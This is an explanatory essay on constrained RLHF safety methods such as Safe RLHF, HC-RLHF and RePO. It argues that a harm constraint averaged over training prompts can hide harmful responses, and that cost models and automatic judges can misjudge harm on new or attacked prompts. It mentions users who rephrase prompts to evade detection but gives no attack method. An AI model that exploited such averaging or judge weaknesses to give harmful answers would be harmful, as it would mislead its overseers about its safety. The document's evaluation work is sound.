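# Whether a safety constraint met in training holds on the prompts a language model meets in use

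## What the training constraint says and what it leaves open

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a refusal is harmless but usually unhelpful. Constrained training methods score the two separately and maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score, averaged over a set of training prompts, below a limit.

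Once the model is in use, people send it prompts that were not in the training set. Most are ordinary requests, some are in languages that training barely covered, and a few come from people who want a harmful answer and will rewrite the prompt until they get one. What meeting the constraint in training implies about the model's answers to these prompts depends first on what the constraint limits.

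### How Safe RLHF trains

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much later work builds on, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats that method's objective as the standard one for constrained RLHF. To produce the data, paid annotators first label each response, marking it safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Then they rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

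Two models learn from these judgements. The reward model gives each prompt x and response y a score R(x, y), fitted so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely people are to find one more helpful than the other. The cost model does the same for harm with a score C(x, y), and a second training term pushes this score above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for the rest. Dai and colleagues explain this term as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose score is exactly zero. Unlike the sign of an ordinary preference score, the sign of a cost score therefore shows whether the model classifies a response as harmful.

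In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy: a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Let P be the prompt distribution used in training, that is, the probabilities with which different prompts occur there. Safe RLHF then solves this problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Both averages are taken over prompts from P and the policy's sampled responses to them. The average cost may not exceed the limit −d, where d is a constant. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. They changed the mix of prompts each round, and from the second round on they added prompts their own researchers had used to break the previous model. Each round's limit therefore applies to a different P.

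The method enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that works as a price on harm. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy moves towards higher values of R − λC, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harm. (A penalty for straying far from the starting model also applies.) In the second, the price itself changes:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

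Here α is a small learning rate. While the average cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and the next policy step gives harm more weight. When the average falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness gets more weight. In the first round λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost two points over the limit would have raised λ to about 1.02 in one update. Because the update uses only the average, a large excess on one prompt raises λ no more than the same total excess spread over many prompts.

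Dai and colleagues estimate the average in that formula with a moving average of the cost model's outputs, which mixes the scores of the current policy with those of its recent predecessors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that alternating methods of this type often fail to converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds that developers deploy the last model that training produced, and that the existing convergence results are often not enough for that model. A cost curve that ends below the limit is therefore weaker evidence that the finished policy meets the constraint than a fresh average of that policy's costs over the training prompts.

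### From every response to an average

Dai and colleagues first required C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt from P and every response that the policy generates. They replaced this pointwise constraint with one on the average because guaranteeing it was "not straightforward using RL methods". In their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), they call the version with the average a relaxed problem and describe d as a means of overshooting the constraint, which amounts to a safety margin.

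Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, attribute the difficulty to having to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary cannot literally meet this requirement, because it gives every next token some positive probability, so every string, including harmful ones, has a nonzero chance of appearing. But training can lower the average cost, which can be estimated from a batch of sampled responses.

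Under the relaxed constraint, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The stricter version also covered only prompts from P, so even if the team had managed to enforce it, responses to prompts that P never produces would still have been unconstrained.

Most later methods still constrain the average cost, even when they don't retrain the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the multiplier during generation, without changing the language model. The calibrated multiplier corresponds to the solution of the same expected-cost problem when the method samples several complete responses and picks one by its combined score, but it is only a heuristic when the method steers generation token by token.

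### The prompt as a starting state

Safe RLHF takes its constraint from the constrained Markov decision process, a framework older than language models. In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on their expected total. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes two ways to apply this framework to a language model. Either each token is an action and the state is the text so far, or the whole response is one action, the prompt is the entire state, and the episode ends after one step. The choice makes little difference to Safe RLHF's constraint, because Safe RLHF assigns its cost score only at the last token of a response. In both cases the prompt is the starting state, and *From r to Q* (2024) defines the distribution of starting states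 as a distribution over prompts.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best from every starting state. Under a constraint, a policy may be feasible (it meets the limit) from one starting state and infeasible from another. Most of the literature therefore poses the problem for one fixed starting state or starting distribution, as Chang (2023) explains in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*.

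Let c(x) be the expected cost of a fixed policy's responses to prompt x, and let P and Q be the distributions of prompts in training and in use. The average cost is Σ P(x)c(x) in training and Σ Q(x)c(x) in use, so the two differ only in how they weight the prompts. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that because the average is linear in the starting distribution, each constraint divides the space of starting distributions into a region where the policy complies and one where it violates the constraint. Meeting the constraint in training puts P in the compliant region but doesn't determine which region Q is in.

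Tercan and Ozay use the example of a pendulum mounted at the surface of a body of water. A controller applies torque to hold it upright, with limits on time spent submerged and on energy use. They computed the best policy for each of three starting distributions: mostly upright, mostly hanging down, and uniform. The policy for upright starts broke the energy limit under most other distributions. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque, and since the limit applied only to the average, that policy could use a lot of torque in positions it seldom met and still satisfy the limit. The policies for the other two distributions used torque more sparingly and met both limits under a wider range of starting distributions, but performed slightly worse.

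The pendulum's controller can behave in any way in each of its 2,500 states, regardless of what it does in the others. A language model uses the same parameters to respond to every prompt, so learning to refuse one request may lead it to refuse similar ones. This gives some reason to hope that a language model will do better than the pendulum's controller, but the carryover would come from how neural networks work, and the constraint does not require it.

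Suppose the language model could represent any policy. Du and colleagues show that, for a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from that model, and then rescales the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one. The prompt distribution affects this policy only through λ, which Zhang and colleagues obtain by minimising an average over prompts. On a new prompt, the ideal policy therefore still weighs harm against helpfulness using the λ that suited P. That λ does not cap the harm on any particular prompt, so if the reward for a harmful answer is high enough, the policy will often give it.

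### Four parts of the harm in use

The harm rate is the share of responses that are actually harmful, a number between 0 and 1. Call it H(Q) when the prompts come from Q. Let C(P) and C(Q) be the average modelled cost under the two distributions, and let C(train) be the average over the finite set of training prompts, all for the same finished policy. Then

H(Q) = C(train) + [C(P) − C(train)] + [C(Q) − C(P)] + [H(Q) − C(Q)]

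The identity needs no assumptions, since everything on the right cancels except H(Q). Its use is to separate problems that call for different evidence:

- C(train) is the only term that training can observe directly.
- C(P) − C(train) is the finite-sample gap. The training prompts are a sample from P, and the policy may do better on them than on other prompts from P.
- C(Q) − C(P) is the shift gap, the effect of a different mix of prompts. Attacks and other languages enter here, because both change Q.
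- H(Q) − C(Q) is the cost-model gap, the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that the cost model reports on the prompts met in use.

Suppose the cost model flags 2% of responses on the training prompts, 3% under P and 6% under Q, while careful human judges would call 9% of the responses under Q harmful. The three gaps are then 1, 3 and 3 percentage points. Any gap can be negative, and two large gaps can cancel, so a small total does not prove that each gap is small. A developer with reliable human labels for responses to prompts from Q can estimate H(Q) directly, without the decomposition, but only for that Q.

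The last subtraction makes sense only if harm and cost are on the same scale, and Safe RLHF's signed scores are not on the scale of a harm rate. They have no fixed range, and the limits of 0, −3 and −3 applied to the average outputs of three separately trained cost models. The developer can convert the scores to a cost between 0 and 1 in at least two ways. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats a response as safe when its score is at most zero, so the share of responses scoring above zero can serve as the modelled cost. The developer can also pass each score through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which in Dai and colleagues' derivation gives the probability that a response is worse than the borderline one. The training constraint limits neither of these costs. σ(−3) is about 0.05, but an average score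 of −3 implies a modelled harm rate of 5% only if the scores do not vary. The developer therefore has to compute C(train) afresh from the individual scores.

The cost-model gap can exist even when Q equals P, because the cost model only approximates human judgement, and there is reason to expect larger errors on new prompts. Dai and colleagues used the same prompts to collect preference data and to run reinforcement learning, so they applied the constraint on prompts like those the cost model was trained on. In that setting, the first round's cost model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly by harm. On safety prompts from elsewhere, *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for models of this type, gives Safe RLHF's released cost model an average score of 61.7, where guessing scores 50. The pairs also differ in kind, so the prompts need not explain the whole drop. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in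 *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a more controlled comparison using reward models, which share the cost model's basic design. Those trained on general chat correctly ranked 75.2% of unseen chat pairs, 66.5% once the responses had been paraphrased or translated, and 62.1% of pairs about maths and code. Those trained on maths fell from 97.1% on maths pairs to 50.5% on other pairs, which is about chance. Accuracy is always relative to some set of prompts and outputs, and according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a figure from one set can mislead about another. Accuracy does not always fall sharply on new data. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), small harm classifiers scored a random harmful response above a random safe one about 93% of the time on two benchmarks absent from their training. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that automatic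 judges of harm lose accuracy on attacked models and on models unlike those used to validate them. The size of the gap under a given Q should therefore be measured with human labels on responses to prompts from that Q, rather than inferred from the cost model's accuracy on its own test set.

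## From sampled prompts to the distribution they came from

Suppose for now that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so that Q equals P. The shift gap is then zero, but the finite-sample gap, C(P) − C(train), remains. It is usually positive, because training adjusts the policy to the particular prompts it uses. In the worst case, a large network could memorise a safe response to each training prompt and respond harmfully to every other prompt.

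Learning theory can bound the gap using only the training prompts, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a network the size of a language model. Testing the finished policy on held-out prompts gives much tighter bounds that don't depend on the model's size.

### Bounds from the training prompts alone

Learning theory has a standard definition of when a class of models, such as all the policies one network can represent, is learnable. The class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some procedure, given enough random examples, has a high probability of finding a model whose average loss is close to the lowest in the class. The same procedure must work whatever distribution the examples come from.

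*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extended the definition to problems with constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of examples, the procedure must now return a model whose average loss is at most ε above the lowest that the constraints allow, and whose constrained averages exceed their limits by at most ε. The extended definition also covers limits that apply to each input separately. For a language model, the examples are prompts, the model is the policy and the constrained average is C(P).

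Their first theorem has two main conditions. The losses must be bounded, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, written d_VC here. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. For yes-or-no classifiers, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Under these conditions, Chamon and Ribeiro conclude, it is enough to solve the constrained problem on N examples for each average, where

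N ≥ a · (d_VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

and a is a fixed constant. Learning without constraints takes the same order of examples, so a constraint does not by itself make a problem need more data.

The constraint carries over because, with this many examples, the sample average and the true average differ by at most ε for every model in the class at once, except with probability δ. The trained model belongs to the class and its sample average is within the limit, so its true average is at most ε over the limit. The bound must hold for all models at once because training uses the examples to choose the model, and a guarantee for each model separately would not cover one selected for doing well on those same examples. The argument also suggests a use for the safety margin in Safe RLHF, since a developer who wants C(P) to be at most zero can train to a limit of −ε.

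The other half of the theorem, about the lowest possible loss, does not hold in general. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) constructs a counterexample with two candidate models and two constraints. Both candidates satisfy the true constraints, but the better one lies exactly on both limits. In any sample, random error pushes it over one limit or the other, so the procedure picks the worse candidate with probability one, however many examples it has. The worse candidate still satisfies both true constraints, so the safety half of the theorem is unaffected. In the terms of Safe RLHF, the failure reduces helpfulness.

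Solving the constrained problem directly is also hard for neural networks, so both papers use the dual problem, in which a multiplier weights each violation, as λ does in Safe RLHF. Chamon and Ribeiro show that, when the losses are convex and some model in the class meets the constraints with a margin, the solution of the sampled dual problem still exceeds the limits on the averages by at most ε. The number of examples needed has the same form as before. The dual approach adds a loss of (1 + the sum of the multipliers) · M · ν, where ν is the error with which the network approximates the ideal function and M measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the model's output. A more expressive network reduces ν but usually has a larger d_VC. Chamon and colleagues later extended the result to non-convex losses under further technical conditions.

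These results come closer to what Safe RLHF does but do not quite cover it. They concern the solution of the dual problem, and the algorithm that Chamon and Ribeiro analyse retrains the model almost to its optimum each time the Lagrange multiplier changes. Safe RLHF instead alternates between short policy updates and multiplier updates. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer holds for this kind of alternation, although alternating worked well in their experiments on classifiers.

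The larger problem is d_VC, which generally grows with the number of parameters, so a billion is a reasonable stand-in for a small language model. With a cost between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (10⁹ + 3)/0.01, or about 10¹¹ prompts, even if the constant a is only 1. One of the experiments described below trained on 72,000. Chamon and colleagues also give an explicit version of the bound, which can be solved for the gap at a given number of prompts. With 72,000 prompts and the same d_VC, it limits the gap to about 400, which is uninformative because a cost between 0 and 1 cannot produce a gap larger than 1.

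Language models may still generalise well from training prompts to other prompts from P. The bound has to hold for every policy the network can represent, including those that memorise the training prompts, and training may rarely find such policies. But the theorem cannot rule them out, so judging whether a particular policy generalises requires other evidence.

### Bounds from held-out prompts

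The developer can set aside n prompts from P before training and run the finished policy on them afterwards. Since these prompts had no influence on the policy, its costs on them are independent draws with expected value C(P). The bound has to cover only one policy instead of all the policies the network could represent, so it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

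Pr(C(P) ≥ test average + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the developer needs about 150 prompts for ε = 0.1, compared with about 10¹¹ under the bound from training prompts. For ε = 0.01 the developer needs about 15,000, because the number of prompts grows as 1/ε². The cost must lie in a known range, as the share of responses flagged by the cost model does but Safe RLHF's raw scores do not.

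Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable costs possible, and this makes it wasteful when harm is rare. Suppose that each response is either harmful or harmless and that the test finds no harmful ones. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which the chance is still at least δ is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

For δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its harmful-response rate is 0.57%, and with 2,100 prompts the limit is 0.14%. With 15,000 prompts it would be 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the Hoeffding bound. If the test finds a few harmful responses, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, replaces the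 rule of three.

The following table combines the Hoeffding figures with some of Kaur's, all at 95% confidence.

| What the test should establish | Condition | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| C(P) is at most 0.1 above the test average | costs between 0 and 1 | 150 |
| C(P) is at most 0.01 above the test average | costs between 0 and 1 | about 15,000 |
| Harm rate below 1% | no harmful response | 299 |
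| Harm rate below 0.1% | no harmful response | 2,995 |
| Harm rate below 0.001% | no harmful response | 299,572 |

The last row requires more prompts than most tests with human judges can include, but rates that low still matter. People query language models billions of times a day (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026), and a harm rate of 0.001% means 10,000 harmful responses per billion queries. A clean result on a small test is weak evidence against harm this rare. Kaur calculates that a policy with a harm rate of 0.1%, a hundred times higher, would still have a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a single harmful response. An automatic judge makes large tests practical, but the bound then applies to the harm the judge flags, and the cost-model gap remains.

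Each of these bounds refers to the distribution the test prompts came from. Kaur's figure of 520 is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Finding no harmful responses to those requests would be weak evidence about the harm rate under P unless P consisted of similar requests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to repeated responses to one fixed prompt, so its bound covers only that prompt. The paper's example also shows that the bound depends on how the model generates text. The same model, given the same prompt, produced no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0 (temperature controls the randomness of the output). A developer therefore has to test the policy with the settings users will get.

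P is also somewhat vague, because developers seldom draw prompts at random from a well-defined distribution. They collect them from several places, and P is whatever larger population the collection represents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats test questions as draws from a hypothetical, unseen population. If the developer shuffles the collection before splitting it, the training and test prompts represent the same population, but the calculation can't show that users' prompts belong to it too.

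### A training method with a built-in test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a constrained training method based on Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF adds a held-out test and returns a policy only if the policy passes.

The rule comes from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An ordinary constraint applies to the model that an algorithm produces. A Seldonian constraint applies to the algorithm:

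Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random data, alg(D) is the model the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable. The person who applies the algorithm chooses g and δ, and its designer has to make sure the inequality holds. Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned treatment policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the original treatment until it had enough data to justify a change, which took three to six months of simulated records.

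In HC-RLHF, g is the average modelled cost minus a threshold τ, that is, g = C(P) − τ. The method first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety test set. It then trains a policy on the training set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

mean cost + κ · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The extra term has two purposes. The policy will later have to pass a test that includes a margin for sampling error, so training should aim below the threshold. Training also compares a great many versions of the policy on the same prompts, and the version that looks best is likely to owe part of its score to luck. Chittepu and colleagues therefore inflate the margin, with

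κ = 4 · t(B)/√B + 2 · t(n)/√n

where B is the batch size in training, n is the number of test prompts, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution that depends on δ and on the number of observations. They chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and a batch of 128 responses, κ is about 0.5, so the mean cost has to be about half a standard deviation below the threshold. Nearly all of this comes from the batch term.

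After training, the policy responds to each test prompt and the cost model scores the responses. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the average,

U = test average + t(n) · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the test costs. If U is low enough, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a policy with g above zero is at most δ. If an unsafe policy passes the test, its true average cost is above the threshold while U, the upper confidence bound on that average, is at or below it. The true average is then above U, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof depends on the split because the policy has to be fixed before any test prompt affects it. Otherwise, the test costs would not be independent draws with the right average.

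The theorem assumes that the test average follows a normal distribution. With thousands of prompts this is usually a good approximation, but rare and very large costs can make it inaccurate. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to an enormous cost, a test of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of missing all such prompts, and then neither the average nor s reflects them. Chittepu and colleagues also give a more conservative version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the normality assumption with a requirement that costs have a known range. If costs ran from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the Hoeffding version would add about 0.68 to the average of 4,000 test costs, compared with 0.10 for the t-test.

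A δ of 0.1 means that each run of the method has at most a 10% chance of returning an unsafe policy. It does not mean that 90% of a policy's responses are safe, since g concerns only the average. A policy that has passed the test may also have less than a 90% chance of being safe, because the guarantee covers all runs, and the definition counts those that return "No Solution Found" as safe. If training always produced policies slightly over the threshold, up to a tenth of them would pass by luck, and every policy that the method returned would be unsafe. The definition also does not specify what to do after a failed test. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to the base model, but the theorem does not show that the base model meets the threshold.

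A test of this type can give a developer reason to withhold a policy, but it can't improve the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) draws this distinction between certifying a model and regulating one, and proposes regulating a model by rejecting some of its outputs to keep its expected risk under control. The test isn't specific to HC-RLHF, so a developer could also apply it to a policy from ordinary Safe RLHF, provided that the test prompts had played no part in training that policy.

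### The threshold in the test

The algorithm as printed has an error when the threshold τ is not zero. It computes U from the raw costs and compares it with zero, although g is the average cost minus τ. Suppose τ = −4 and the policy's average cost is −2. The policy is unsafe by the definition, because g = 2, but U would be only slightly above −2 and the policy would pass. The proof has the same error, because it equates the expected raw cost with g, which is correct only when τ = 0. The method allows only thresholds of zero or below, so the printed test is correct at τ = 0 and too lenient at every other allowed threshold. Subtracting τ from every cost before computing U, or comparing U with τ, would correct the test.

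The threshold is also hard to interpret as a level of harm. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the training term that ties the sign of Safe RLHF's cost scores to harm. The remaining loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would therefore leave the loss unchanged, but could move a policy's average score from one side of the threshold to the other. Before relying on a threshold of 0 or −9, a developer would have to use human labels to check how much harm it corresponds to.

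### What the experiments add

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 data points per run. Every policy passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. This is just below the 10% the guarantee allows, and at least 29 runs were needed to get below it. The limit is also somewhat optimistic because the runs used data resampled from one dataset and so were not fully independent. Since no policy failed the test, the experiment never showed the test stopping an unsafe policy, so it supports the training stage more than the test.

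A second experiment used a model of 3 billion parameters, with 72,000 prompts for training, 4,000 for the safety test, and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF produced a policy that met the threshold in all five cases, while Safe RLHF failed to do so at −9 and −12. The team ran each threshold only once, which it concedes is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint. Safe RLHF might also have met the lower thresholds with a larger safety margin. The error in the test as printed does not affect these results, which come from a separate held-out set.

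There was no sign that the stricter constraint made the model less helpful. On 100 unseen prompts, an automatic judge (GPT-4o mini) rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

### What makes a held-out test weaker

The formulas assume that the developer uses the test set once and that its prompts are independent. In practice both assumptions often fail.

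A developer whose policy fails the test will naturally change something in training and try again on the same test prompts. If ten unsafe policies each have a 10% chance of passing, and their results are roughly independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. HC-RLHF's inflated margin corrects for repeated comparisons during training but not for repeated tests. The safest remedy is a new test set for each attempt. Another, which may need fewer prompts, is to fix the maximum number of attempts k in advance and run each test with δ/k in place of δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, allowing ten attempts raises the number of prompts required by the Hoeffding formula from about 15,000 to about 26,500. This correction works only if the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that the policy failed. It no longer holds if the developer reads the harmful responses and trains against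 them, because the test set has then become training data.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a different problem. Test sets often contain families of prompts, for example ones that someone wrote from the same template, and a policy tends to treat the members of a family alike. A hundred variants of one request then provide much less information than a hundred unrelated requests. The usual correction is the design effect,

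1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 4,000 prompts in families of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8 and the effective sample size is about 833. The Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence would grow from about 0.019 to 0.042. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into formulas for independent prompts is only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

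How much this matters varies widely between test sets:

- In *FUSE*, a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, 200 harmful queries count as 162, so an interval that ignores the overlap is too narrow by a factor of only 1.11, according to *FUSE* (2026).
- Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for families of questions. The correction raised them by 10% on one reading-comprehension test and about threefold on another. On a set of maths questions that repeats each question in several languages, they rose by a factor of 1.9.
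- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, generates its questions from a small set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, and the effective sample size is about 130, a fortieth of the number of questions.

None of these figures comes from a Safe RLHF test set, so a developer would have to estimate ρ for their own prompts and policy. Families also matter when a developer divides a collection into training and test sets. A random split can put prompts from the same family in both sets, and the test then partly measures how the policy responds to prompts very similar to those it was trained on. Assigning each whole family to one set avoids this.

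Sampling several responses to each prompt looks like an inexpensive way to enlarge a test, but it replaces new prompts only in part. Miller splits the variance of a test average into two components. With K responses to each of n prompts,

variance = (V_between + V_within/K) / n

where V_between is the variance of the expected cost c(x) from prompt to prompt, and V_within is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. A larger K reduces only the second component, while a larger n reduces both. In Miller's example, where the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four responses per prompt halve the variance. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, which is what tripling the number of prompts would achieve.

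How much extra responses per prompt improve an estimate of harm depends on how the harmful responses are spread across prompts. If 1% of prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, V_within is zero and extra responses don't improve the estimate. If every prompt has the same 1% chance, V_between is zero and an extra response improves the estimate as much as an extra prompt. Real policies fall between these cases. Kaur discusses a published result for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. With prompts as the unit, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were affected. The count of prompts therefore isn't enough to calculate the share of harmful responses among all 1,640, and treating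 those responses as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

Sampling extra responses to each prompt is more useful for identifying risky prompts than for estimating C(P). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1.0 produces at least one harmful output for many more prompts than a single response would suggest. For a fixed total number of responses, the estimate of C(P) has the smallest variance when each response is to a different, independently drawn prompt.

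Even a test with enough independent prompts, used only once, bounds the average cost only under P. Kaur points out that a policy could pass a test of any size and still respond harmfully to most users if it fails on prompts that the test distribution almost never produces. Chittepu and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for a stationary prompt distribution, one that stays the same between training and use. They expect this assumption to fail in practice, because harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common and users may rephrase their requests to evade detection.

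## Averages that hide harmful responses

A policy can pass a large held-out test of its average cost and still respond harmfully to many prompts from P, because very safe responses to other prompts can offset the harmful ones.

### How much harm a met average allows

Peng, Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A dataset has two prompts. The policy's response to the first costs −10 and its response to the second costs +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are harmful. The share can be higher still. If a share h of the responses cost +5 and the rest cost −10, then

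average cost = 5h − 10(1 − h) = 15h − 10

Suppose a cost model scores each harmful response +5 and each harmless one −10. If a fraction h of responses is harmful, the average cost is 15h − 10, which is at most zero as long as h is at most 2/3. The limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds would still allow 7/15 of responses, or 47%, to be harmful. If the harm is milder and each harmful response scores only +1, a limit of zero allows 10/11 of responses, or 91%, to be harmful.

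Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. They call a policy expected safe on a dataset if its average cost there is at most zero, and critically safe if every prompt-response pair has a cost of at most zero. Every critically safe policy is expected safe, but the example shows that an expected safe policy may not be critically safe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer. Safe RLHF's update rule would suggest this result, because λ shrinks once the average is below the limit.

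Safety compensation depends on scores that can be positive or negative. If each harmful response scored 1 and each harmless one 0, the average would be the harm rate, which a constraint could cap at 1%. Even then, the policy could respond harmfully every time to 1% of prompts, such as all those on one uncommon subject.

The same problem occurs in older applications of constrained reinforcement learning. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, using simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their averages did not hide the violation. One algorithm met the budget with an average cost of 19, but its CVaR was 139.

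### Penalising only the harmful part

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0), so that very safe responses no longer offset harmful ones. In the two-prompt example, the average of C is −2.5, but the average of C⁺ is +2.5. The average of C⁺ is zero only if harmful responses have probability zero.

Their theorem uses this to turn the pointwise constraint into a penalty. Maximising helpfulness subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response is equivalent to

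max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0: E[R] − β · KL − λ · E[C⁺]

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the policy has any chance of a harmful response, E[C⁺] is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression as low as one likes. Only a critically safe policy avoids this, and a language model that samples from its full vocabulary cannot strictly be one. In practice RePO therefore works with a finite λ, which it updates by

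λ(new) = min(λ + α · batch average of C⁺, λ_max)

This λ never decreases, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF. At each step, RePO also splits the batch into responses with a cost of at most zero and responses with a positive cost. The first group influences the policy only through helpfulness, and the second through a weighted combination of helpfulness and harm.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with these results:

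| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

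The average costs and the cost model's classifications were measured on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the training prompts, so they are close to measurements under P. In one clear case of safety compensation, Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average cost to almost seven points below zero, but the cost model still flagged 23% of its responses.

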